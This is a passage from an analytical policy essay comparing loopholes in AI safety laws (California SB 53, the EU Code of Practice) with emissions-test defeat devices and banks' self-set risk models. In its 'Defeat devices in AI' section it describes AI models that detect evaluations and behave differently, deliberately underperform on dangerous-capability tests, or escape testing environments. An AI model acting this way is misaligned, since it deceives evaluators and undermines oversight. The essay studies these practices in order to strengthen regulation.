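California largely lets each developer decide what counts as "substantially modified," though its framework must describe how it decides, presumably so that minor fixes don't each require a new risk report. A developer could define a substantial modification as one that raises its main test scores by more than ten points over the previous version, then issue four updates that each add eight points. The model would then score 32 points higher than the version in the last report, but none of the updates would have required a new one. Readers could at least see the definition and object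 to it, because the framework is public.

The Code makes this harder. It lists further training, new tools and more computing power while the model is running as examples of changes that may require an updated report. SB 53's count of training operations does not include the last two. When a deliberate change undermines the earlier justification, the developer must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The six-monthly update is a further check on gradual change, although a developer that will release a more capable model within a month can skip it.

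Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Without that exception, lending a model to outside testers would count as deployment. A developer could exploit the exception by giving 200 corporate customers an "evaluation preview" for three months, collecting some feedback, and publishing no report while the customers used the model for their ordinary work. The word "primary" limits this scheme, because contracts and invoices would help a court determine the preview's main purpose.

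In California, a developer does not have to publish a report on a model that only its employees use, because no third party receives it. Such a model can still escape the developer's control or be stolen. SB 53 therefore requires the developer's framework to cover risks from internal use. This includes how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define.

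The confidential summaries are the main check on internal use, and a developer could make them nearly empty. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. If it committed in its framework to only one brief assessment a year, it would have little to summarise for the other three quarters. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so only officials could notice how little they contained.

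Signatories to the Code agree to evaluate models throughout development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. "Use" expressly includes the developer's own use. But the full assessment and the model report are due only before the model goes on the market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A developer could keep its strongest model in-house for a year, describe all its work with the model as prototyping, and argue that the Act did not apply.

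That argument could well fail, because another recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If the developer later sold the model, its report would also have to describe how the model had been used, including in building other models, but the year of internal use would already be over.

### The "similarly safe" exception

The Code eases several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the same risk. The reference model has normally been through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, illustrates the purpose with Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

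A new model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight but state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. Nor can the models have any known difference that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk. A model that qualifies for every risk does not need outside evaluators, a published summary or six-monthly updates.

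The scores depend on how the developer elicits each model's capabilities. Suppose a developer tests an older model and a new one without tools, and both score 40 per cent. With a programming environment, the older model would still score 40 per cent, but the new one would score 70. Because the developer tested without tools, the new model qualifies to skip outside evaluation, even though an outside evaluator is the person most likely to have tried the programming environment.

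The Code has some protection against this. A test that leaves out an obviously useful tool is probably not state-of-the-art, and a developer that knows about the 70 per cent cannot claim to know of no relevant difference. The developer must also add a safety margin for measurement error and justify its use of the exception to the AI Office. A developer that never tries the programming environment is in a stronger position, since it can honestly say it knows of no difference. The AI Office can object by relying on the words "reasonably foreseen", but the exception still gives developers some reason not to look hard for differences.

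Developers could also chain comparisons. Model B may be slightly more capable than model A and still qualify for the exception. If B has completed its own assessment, it can serve as the reference for C, and C for D. Five steps of three points each would produce a model 15 points above A, with no outside evaluation since A's. The Code does not expressly require developers to compare each model with the original, but the exception does not apply if there are other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

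Developers must otherwise use outside evaluators. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models in addition to the developer's own staff. The only other exemption is for developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The European think tank interface argued during the drafting that this should be the sole exemption, and only after a four-week search. That would have removed the "similarly safe" exemption, but it would also have required outside tests for many minor models when qualified evaluators were scarce.

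### What developers can leave out

The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers also writes that companies "must publish" these summaries, which is stronger than the Code's requirement. A developer could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report.

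The AI Office would lose no information if that argument succeeded. It receives the framework unredacted, and the model report too unless national security law requires redactions. The report must describe how evaluators elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A regulator with that material could often see that a test was weak. Outside researchers might have the time and expertise to notice first, but they would not have the material.

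California relies much more on public readers, so omissions are more serious there. SB 53 allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer could publish a low score and black out the number of attempts as a trade secret. It would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. It would also have to keep the unredacted document for five years, so an investigator could later recover the number.

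Leaving the number out would be easier. The report published with a new model need only summarize the risk assessments and their results. A summary necessarily omits things, and developers don't have to flag or explain omissions as they do redactions. The main limit is the ban on misleading statements, which would apply if the summary made the test sound more thorough than it was.

Even redactions made for legitimate reasons can remove most of the evidence a reader would want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic under an agreement that let the company redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic made these redactions under the agreement, not under SB 53.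 It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator can use a table like this to tell readers what is missing.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

A developer's framework binds it only to what the framework says, so avoidance can take place at the drafting stage, before there is a model to test. Compare two invented commitments:

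- "We will test every new model for hacking ability with at least ten attempts per task, full access to tools and no training to refuse. We will not release a model that solves more than half the tasks until stronger safeguards are in place."
- "We assess hacking ability using methods we consider appropriate, and take the results into account when deciding whether to release a model."

Both commitments describe how the developer "approaches" the subject, which is all SB 53 requires. The first gives a regulator several things to check, while a developer could hardly break the second without skipping the assessment completely. The law is meant to make voluntary promises binding, but because it penalises departures from the framework, the first commitment carries more legal risk, and companies have a reason to make vaguer promises.

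Legislators knew they were leaving the content open. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. A later Assembly analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to ensure safety. An openly vague framework is therefore arguably consistent with the law's purpose.

The rule on amendments is more troubling, because a developer has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so readers could learn of it only after a model has been released. Suppose a developer's published framework delays release when a model solves half the hacking tasks, and a new model solves 60 per cent. The developer could raise the threshold to 70 per cent on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. A court might hold that the published version binds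 the company until it publishes another, but this is not clear from the statute. A release report that implied the model had passed under the published threshold would probably be misleading.

European developers also write their own frameworks, but under tighter conditions. For the main risks, they must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain why their use of those levels keeps risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things. For each model, they must give the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the risk is acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that would no longer be true. If one of those conditions arises, the developer has reason to update the report.

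A developer could still choose generous levels and defend them at length, but the duty to justify them leaves evidence that can be checked later. If the developer wrote that its model was safe because it could not complete a particular kind of attack, and someone then showed that the model could, the AI Office would have a specific statement to challenge.

The Code also partly protects against the process Edelman described, in which firms' own habits come to define compliance. It requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice", and it defines best practice partly as what developers accept among themselves. If every large developer allowed one attempt per task, that could become best practice, but their agreement alone would not make it state of the art.

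The Code's broadest safeguard is its rule of interpretation, under which signatories agree that all its commitments "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". This resembles an *anti-avoidance rule* in tax law, a general rule that lets an authority disregard arrangements designed to escape the purpose of the specific rules. The Code's rule would help the AI Office against the chain of comparisons, for instance, since five small steps that avoid outside evaluation do nothing to assess risk. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a developer that has completed every step in the Code could still be in breach of the Act.

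SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrower, since it would not reach a weak test whose weakness the developer openly describes.

### The case for leaving the rules open

Many of these openings exist because the drafters did not want to require methods that might soon be out of date. If a law had required ten attempts at short hacking puzzles, developers might still be running that test on models that can now work unsupervised for hours. Similarly, under the Code, a developer whose new safety measures achieve equal or better results more efficiently should get credit for advancing the field.

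Singer and colleagues add that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. On this view, a vague framework is useful because legislators can learn from it what companies will not promise voluntarily. This argument holds only if legislators act on what they learn and the public is safe enough in the meantime. Singer and colleagues also treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make while implementing the law.

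California's government is already reconsidering its rules. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These are proposals, and state standards could still be too rigid or go out of date.

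A less rigid option would be to let developers choose their tests but require them to describe those tests fully. California could require every release report to state how many attempts evaluators allowed, which tools the model had, and whether they tested a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. Developers could still change their methods as the science improved, but they could no longer publish a low score without showing how much effort went into the testing. The Code already requires most of this information in reports to the AI Office, so developers that have signed it would have little extra work.

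## The enforcement record in vehicle emissions testing

Unlike AI developers, makers of cars and truck engines had to pass a fixed laboratory test for every type of engine before selling it. Engineers therefore knew the exact test conditions, and many engines in the United States and Europe ran much cleaner in those conditions than on the road.

### American truck engines, 1987 to 1998

To sell a heavy-duty diesel engine in the United States, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each engine family and model year. *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*, a 2002 opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the procedure. The manufacturer ran a representative engine through a fixed laboratory test and reported its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and to airborne particles that harm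 health. The limit was 4.0 grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of work.

The manufacturer also had to describe any part of the design that sensed conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusted the emission controls in response. The EPA used these descriptions to look for *defeat devices*, components that weaken pollution control in conditions likely to arise in normal driving. The law bans these devices. The numerical limit applied in the laboratory, and the ban was meant to ensure that the results also held on the road.

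Computers controlled the timing of fuel injection in these engines and kept NOx within the limit during the test. The EPA alleged that on the highway the computer changed the timing to save fuel, which raised NOx to 8 to 12 grams, two or three times the limit. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that Margo Oge, who ran the agency's Office of Mobile Sources, said the software sensed timing, speed and temperature, so an engine stayed clean only in conditions similar to the test.

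According to Oge, the agency discovered this in 1997. After one company's engine failed an emissions test, the company had to let officials examine it. The officials tested the engine more rigorously than usual and found that it polluted far more than it should. The agency had also begun to measure emissions from trucks on the road. When officials spoke to other manufacturers, they realised that the practice was common.

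In October 1998 the US government announced a settlement with Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo. The seven companies had sold 1.3 million engines with defeat devices, according to the EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*. They agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, the largest civil penalty in US environmental law at the time, and to spend more than $1 billion in all. That is about $64 in penalties and $770 in total per engine.

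The penalties were small compared with the value of the fuel the engines saved. In 2002 the EPA estimated that bringing one of these engines from its actual rate of 6.0 grams down to a new limit of 2.5 would add $3,620 in fuel costs over the engine's lifetime. The agency had earlier expected no lasting fuel cost from going from the old limit of 4.0 grams to 2.5, so most of the $3,620 probably reflects what the engines had saved by exceeding the old limit. Truck owners received that saving, but a manufacturer whose engines burned more fuel than its rivals' would have struggled to sell them. The companies said they could not remove the devices immediately without making their engines unmarketable.

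The settlement gave the manufacturers until October 2002 to remove the devices and to make their new engines meet the 2.5-gram limit, which would otherwise have applied 15 months later. Detroit Diesel and Caterpillar later asked the court for more time because costs had risen. Cummins, which had invested heavily to meet the deadline, opposed the request, and the court refused it. A company that has paid to comply properly has good reason to want the rule enforced against its competitors.

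The manufacturers denied intending to circumvent the standards. They said the EPA had known about their electronic controls for years and had approved the test. Oge replied that none of them had ever told the agency that they were using these devices, or how. The manufacturers also argued that the regulations did not clearly prohibit their injection timing. No court decided these points, because the companies settled without admitting liability. They had little choice, since they needed new certificates to keep their factories running. A vice president at Mack complained that the agency "held a gun to our head" by threatening to withhold certificates for 1999.

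The companies complied creatively with the 4.0-gram limit. Their engines met it in the only test that counted toward compliance but exceeded it on the highway, where trucks do much of their work. But the companies probably violated the ban on defeat devices, since highway driving is plainly a normal use of a truck. Their best argument was that the EPA had known about the designs and approved them, which would have made punishment unfair. But the rules required manufacturers to describe such devices in their applications, so if they had told the agency, they should have had documents to prove it.

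The ban on defeat devices worked much like an anti-avoidance rule. It gave the EPA a case against manufacturers whose engines had passed the specific test.

### Volkswagen

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the study, which was published in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

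*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), a later British judgment, explains how Volkswagen's software worked. The software checked whether the car was following the predictable driving pattern of the official test. If so, the engine recirculated a large share of its exhaust, which lowers the combustion temperature and so produces less NOx. Once the driver accelerated in a way that did not fit the test, usually within seconds, the software switched to a second mode with less recirculation and much more NOx, in which the car would have failed the test. Lawyers for 86,000 British owners put the emissions at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests*.

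When American regulators asked about the university's results, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, according to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015. It also carried out a recall that did little to reduce emissions. It admitted to the software only after regulators said they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to charges including conspiracy to defraud the government and obstruction of justice.

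Volkswagen installed the software in 11 million vehicles and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. That is about €2,900 per vehicle, several times what the truck settlement cost per engine.

In both cases, software kept emissions low in test conditions and let them rise on the road. A company can break the ban on defeat devices without lying to anyone, but Volkswagen also committed fraud because it knew what the software was for, hid it, and gave regulators false explanations. The truck manufacturers' conduct would also have been fraud if they had knowingly misled the EPA about their designs, but the settlement did not resolve whether they had.

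Volkswagen argued in the English courts that the right comparison was between a car's road emissions with and without the software, so the car's test result was irrelevant. It also argued that lower emissions of other pollutants could make up for the extra NOx. The court rejected both arguments in 2020. McBarnet warns that creative compliance can shade into fraud, but a company caught in a fraud can also try to present it afterwards as a dispute over definitions.

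### Thermal windows and the engine-protection exception

After the Volkswagen scandal, British, German and French authorities tested other manufacturers' diesel cars. The British government found no software like Volkswagen's, but many of the cars emitted far more than the limit on the road. This was not unlawful in itself, because the limits for cars of that period applied only in the laboratory test, as both sides in the later British litigation agreed. The manufacturers could still have broken the law if the high emissions came from a defeat device.

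Many of the cars had a *thermal window*, a range of temperatures within which the engine fully recirculated its exhaust. In colder or hotter weather it recirculated less, and NOx emissions rose. The official test took place at 20 to 30°C, well inside the window. Manufacturers said they needed the window because recirculated exhaust leaves soot, which can clog valves and filters. EU law allows a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely.

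The manufacturers had some evidence for this. Renault recorded about 6,000 incidents a month affecting its recirculation systems between 2003 and 2007, though not all of them compromised safety. After the scandal, however, all the lead manufacturers in the British case issued software updates for some of their cars that substantially widened the conditions for high recirculation. They did not change the official figures for how often filters needed cleaning or how quickly parts wore out. The owners' lawyers argued that the supposed risks had therefore been small in practice. Engineers may instead have learned to manage the soot better, but the updates still weaken the claim that the original conditions had to be so narrow.

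The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the exception strictly. In C-693/18 (2020), it held that the exception covers only sudden damage that creates an immediate hazard while someone is driving, which rules out gradual clogging and wear. C-128/20 (2022) concerned a thermal window of 15 to 33°C. The court held that this was a defeat device because much of Europe is often colder than 15°C, and that the exception could not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

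On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London took a much narrower view of the ban. About 1.6 million owners had brought claims, and the court examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The owners alleged roughly 40 defeat devices, but said that only about seven of these recognised the test cycle and that none worked exactly as Volkswagen's had.

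Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense the test, or conditions at the test's boundary, and that its purpose, judged objectively, must be to make the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. She treated the 2020 European ruling as binding but not the later one, which came after Britain had left the EU's legal system.

| Question | EU Court of Justice | High Court, July 2026 |
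|---|---|---|
| Is a thermal window a defeat device? | Yes, if it weakens emission control in normal driving conditions | Only if its purpose is to do better when it senses the test or its boundary |
| Does the exception cover gradual wear? | No | No |
| Can it cover a device that operates for most of the year? | No | Yes |
| Can it apply if another technical solution was available? | No | Possibly, but the manufacturer must meet a fairly high bar |

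Her main reason was that the owners' reading had no sensible limit. The owners accepted that their definition would cover a device that reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment, at −10°C. That definition would have made nearly every diesel car of the period unlawful. At the other extreme, some manufacturers' arguments would have let them do almost whatever they liked on the road as long as the car passed the test.

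Cockerill also saw that manufacturers could easily avoid a ban on recognising the exact test by setting a device to respond to slightly wider conditions, which she called the test's "foothills". She therefore included such devices in the ban if the manufacturer had set them close to the test's limits without a good reason.

One Mercedes device fitted this description. It held the engine's coolant at a lower temperature, which stopped the car from cutting back recirculation as the engine warmed up. It worked only when the outside air was between 15 and 35°C, and it ran on a timer that lasted 1,300 to 1,600 seconds for a typical start. The official test lasted 1,180 seconds. The owners' lawyers relied heavily on Mercedes's inability to explain what the timer was for. Cockerill found that this was a defeat device, although the owners had not proved that it made the emission controls less effective.

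The judge rejected most of the other allegations. According to the owners' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), only three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën, contained prohibited devices. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) explains that under a wider definition the court would have found more prohibited devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Many failed because the owners could not prove the effect on emissions. Engineers had to restore the cars' original software and test them in the laboratory and on the road, but so many other factors influence NOx that no method of isolating a single setting's effect was entirely satisfactory.

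Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the judge refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October. Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly (Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026)). Mercedes has told a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no losses, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

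The two courts disagree about how far a general ban should reach. The European reading protects the purpose of the emissions rules better, but it can also catch ordinary engineering compromises, which the manufacturer then has to justify. The British reading gives manufacturers more certainty but requires evidence of what a device was for, and most of that evidence is in the manufacturer's files. Few regulators could afford many cases like the British one, in which Mercedes said it had spent £7 million disclosing more than 670,000 documents, of which only 150 ended up in the trial bundles.

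### The gap in fuel use, and what road tests changed

The gap between laboratory and road fuel use can grow large without any proof of a defeat device. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), the ICCT compared official figures for European cars with records from drivers, leasing companies and others. In 2001, the average new car used about 8 per cent more fuel on the road than in the official test. By 2017, the gap was 39 per cent.

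A widening gap between official and on-road emissions can cancel out most of an apparent improvement. The official average for carbon dioxide, which is proportional to the fuel burned, fell by 30 per cent, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Adding the ICCT's gap to each figure gives roughly 184 and 165 grams on the road, a fall of only 10 per cent.

Some gap between official ratings and on-road fuel use is inevitable, because people drive fast, carry luggage and use air conditioning. These habits are unlikely to explain why the gap grew so much. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found from Dutch fuel records that it rose sharply after governments introduced stricter policies based on the official ratings. This timing suggests that manufacturers were responding to the value of a good rating. They could do so lawfully,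 for example by preparing test cars in ways the procedure allowed.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers benefited overall. The misleading ratings led some people to choose the wrong car, but gaming the test cost manufacturers less than real improvements would have, and the lower prices more than made up for the mistakes. The extra carbon dioxide mostly harms people other than the buyers. Weak safety evaluations could have a similar effect in AI, where customers would get cheaper models sooner while everyone else shared the risk of a catastrophe.

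From 2017, new types of car in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment. Cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx in this test, so it did not immediately close the gap between laboratory and road emissions. But it covered a far wider range of driving, and a design that worked only in the laboratory was no longer enough. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from diesel cars that had to pass the road test than from earlier ones.

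The EU also made it harder for manufacturers to hide how their cars controlled emissions. From May 2016, they had to describe the normal emission controls and any conditions in which a car departed from them. By July 2017, they also had to declare that the car contained no prohibited defeat device. The drafters of the road test expected further attempts to detect testing, which a car's software could do by noticing when measuring equipment collects data from the engine's computer. If this collection affects the car's emissions, the authorities must treat the feature responsible as a defeat device.

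The results were different for fuel use, because the road test set no limit on it. The gap between laboratory and road fuel use shrank after the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test, but a later ICCT study of cars in Germany found that it then grew again, from about 8 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2022. Manufacturers still had reasons to do well in the laboratory.

### Defeat devices in AI

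In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, applies the concept to AI models. His definition has three parts, all of which must be present:

- **Discriminator:** some feature of the input distinguishes evaluation from ordinary use.
- **Concealed swap:** the model behaves differently depending on that feature, and neither the model nor its operator discloses this.
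- **Gap:** the model does better on the test's stated criterion during evaluation than in ordinary use.

If φ is the score on the stated criterion, the third part requires that

E_eval[φ] − E_deploy[φ] ≥ Δ > 0,

where the two terms are the average scores in evaluation and in ordinary use, and Δ is the smallest gap that counts.

Ferrara distinguishes the *stated criterion* of a test, such as a score or a measured level of NOx, from its *intended criterion*, which is accurate measurement of the underlying property. Volkswagen's cars met the stated criterion but prevented the test from measuring their real emissions. A low score is the favourable result on a test of dangerous abilities, so a model that deliberately underperforms meets the stated criterion for approval while preventing evaluators from learning what it can do. Ferrara's distinction is close to McBarnet's distinction between a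 rule's wording and its purpose, applied to a measurement.

Researchers have found that some AI models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Ferrara argues that this can result from training even if no one designed it, so he leaves intention out of his definition. He also applies the definition to deliberate choices by companies, such as when Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in a public leaderboard.

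The definition separates some of the vehicle cases quite well. The truck engines had defeat devices if the manufacturers never disclosed them, as the EPA said, but not if the agency knew about them, as the manufacturers said. Thermal windows are harder to classify. An undisclosed one could meet all three conditions even if engineers had a good reason for it, whereas the High Court would ask about its purpose.

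It makes sense to ignore intention when deciding whether an AI test result is reliable, since a misleading score is equally misleading if nobody planned it. Intention matters more when deciding on a punishment. A developer that does not know its model behaves differently under test has made an honest error. If the developer finds out and still presents the score as reliable, its position is closer to Volkswagen's after the West Virginia study.

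Ferrara hopes the term will also bring the enforcement methods of emissions law to AI, including strict liability (liability without proof of fault). The British ruling, two months after his paper, makes that less certain. Legislators who wanted strict liability for AI would need to write it into the law.

The EPA and the West Virginia researchers both found the problem by measuring engines in conditions the manufacturers had not chosen. Repeating the official tests would not have revealed it. An AI regulator could similarly ask outsiders to test a model with tasks and tools its developer did not select, and compare the results with the published scores.

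That comparison would be harder to interpret than an exhaust measurement. NOx is a physical quantity, and the university needed only three cars and portable equipment to show that two of them were far above the limit, but no instrument measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Two careful teams could reach different scores because one put more effort into elicitation, so a lower score would not show concealment. Ordinary use is not a reliable check either, because very few customers attempt the dangerous tasks, and those who do have good reason to hide it.

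The AI laws also don't set a single test. Under emissions law, every manufacturer of a given type of engine faced the same routine and the same limit, which gave engineers a target but also gave outsiders a standard for comparison. Under SB 53, a developer can choose an easy test, run it on exactly the model it sells and report the score accurately. The model behaves the same way throughout, so there is no swap and no defeat device in Ferrara's sense. A ban modelled on emissions law would cover a developer that secretly tested one version and released another, but not one that chose an easy test.

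## Statistical studies of banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Many large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate lets them operate with less of their shareholders' money. This makes them a closer match for AI developers than car makers are, since car makers could not choose the test that their engines had to pass. Banks also report many thousands of estimates, which economists can compare with each other and with later losses.

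### Capital, risk weights and internal risk models

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. Suppose a bank has made €100 million of loans, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million from its shareholders. The shareholders' money is its *capital*, and the bank can lose all of it before depositors are at risk. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so the public bears part of the cost of reckless lending, and banks tend to hold less capital than would be best for society. Regulators therefore set a minimum. Most banks treat capital as more expensive than borrowing, although some economists dispute that it is.

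The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international minimum for bank capital. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave each type of asset a *risk weight*, the share of its value that counts towards the requirement. Cash had a weight of 0 per cent, loans secured on homes 50 and ordinary company loans 100. Capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. A bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether the company was thriving or close to collapse. Struggling companies paid more interest, so banks had an incentive to make riskier loans.

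The second agreement, Basel II, published in 2004, let banks replace these fixed weights with their own statistical models, called *internal risk models*, with a supervisor's approval. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula that the Committee wrote converts the estimate into a risk weight. Under the advanced version of the system, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

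Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German banks, give figures that show what a small difference in the estimate is worth. Here they are for an unsecured loan of €10 million:

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default within a year | 0.38% | 0.49% |
| Risk weight | 65% | 73% |
| Capital required | €519,000 | €585,000 |

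Nobody could tell from one borrower which estimate was right. But across a whole bank, €1 billion of capital would support about €17.1 billion of such loans under the higher estimate and €19.3 billion under the lower one.

### One borrower, several estimates

Models built in good faith can produce different risk estimates, so a low estimate alone does not prove that a bank manipulated its model. German banks switched to Basel II one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Between 2008 and 2012, a bank could therefore have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own risk estimates and others still under fixed weights, and it reported estimates for both. Because many companies also borrowed from several banks, Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one of them affected capital. The estimates that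 affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

They were also too low. For the loans whose capital depended on the estimates, banks predicted that 1.8 per cent would default within a year, and 2.6 per cent did. For their other loans they predicted 2.6 per cent, and 2.2 per cent did. The bias was greatest among the borrowers that banks rated safest:

| Borrowers, by the bank's estimate | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 on the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 on actual defaults |
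|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76 per cent more, if the requirement had followed actual defaults. Sorting loans by the bank's own estimate exaggerates the pattern a little, because honest underestimates collect in the first row. But honest overestimates would collect in the last row, so defaults there should have been lower than estimated, and they were not.

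Whether the banks knew their estimates were too low is harder to establish. One innocent explanation is that companies borrow from whichever bank is most optimistic about them, which is usually one whose model has underestimated their risk. But a bank that believed a borrower was safe should have charged it a lower interest rate, and these banks charged the same company a higher rate on loans under the new system. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that banks understood the risk and left it out of their reports. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of estimates, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

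The bias came mainly from new loans. When a portfolio moved to the new system, banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans, where a supervisor would have noticed a change. By 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible explanation is that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's management, into the models. Behn and colleagues say that banks "optimized" the rules and do not allege fraud.

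The design provides strong evidence that estimates fall when capital depends on them. The order of approval is unlikely to explain the fall, because supervisors approved the better models first, which should have made the estimates that affected capital more accurate. It is harder to tell from this design whether the fall came from a deliberate policy or from many small decisions that all happened to favour the bank.

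Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, made a similar comparison in the United States, where groups of banks often share a single large loan. They compared quarterly estimates from 15 very large banks on nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, and another's averaged 69 per cent above it.

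Plosser and Santos also followed each bank over time and found that when its capital ratio fell, its risk estimates fell relative to other banks'. They checked this because a persistent gap between banks could just reflect different attitudes to risk, since a bank less worried about risk might both hold little capital and estimate low risk. The link between capital and estimates was stronger for loans that made up a large part of the bank's lending, and for loans to private companies, about which less public information exists. The risk estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, so the banks had apparently used information to set rates that they left out of their risk reports.

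This rules out fixed differences in temperament or skill fairly well. But Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates only with one another, not with later defaults, so they cannot say whether the low estimates were wrong or the high ones too cautious. Some of the banks were also in a trial period in which the estimates did not yet determine their capital. If capital requirements influenced those banks' estimates, the banks would have had to be preparing for the end of the trial.

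The two studies also differ on where the bias is greatest. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with estimated risk for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues expect banks to understate risk most for safe borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saves a lot of capital, and find this in their data. Plosser and Santos reason that banks need a larger reduction for risky borrowers to save the same amount, and they find more bias there. Both findings may be right, since the studies measure bias differently, but they provide little support for a theory that could explain either one.

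### Risk reports when capital runs short

Loans take months or years to go bad, but banks also trade shares, bonds and currencies, and they can see every day whether their trading losses were larger than expected. They report a *value at risk*, the loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors check this figure by *back-testing*, which means counting the days, called exceptions, on which losses were larger. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone and must satisfy its supervisor that its model is sound. With ten or more, it is in the red zone and may lose permission to use the model.

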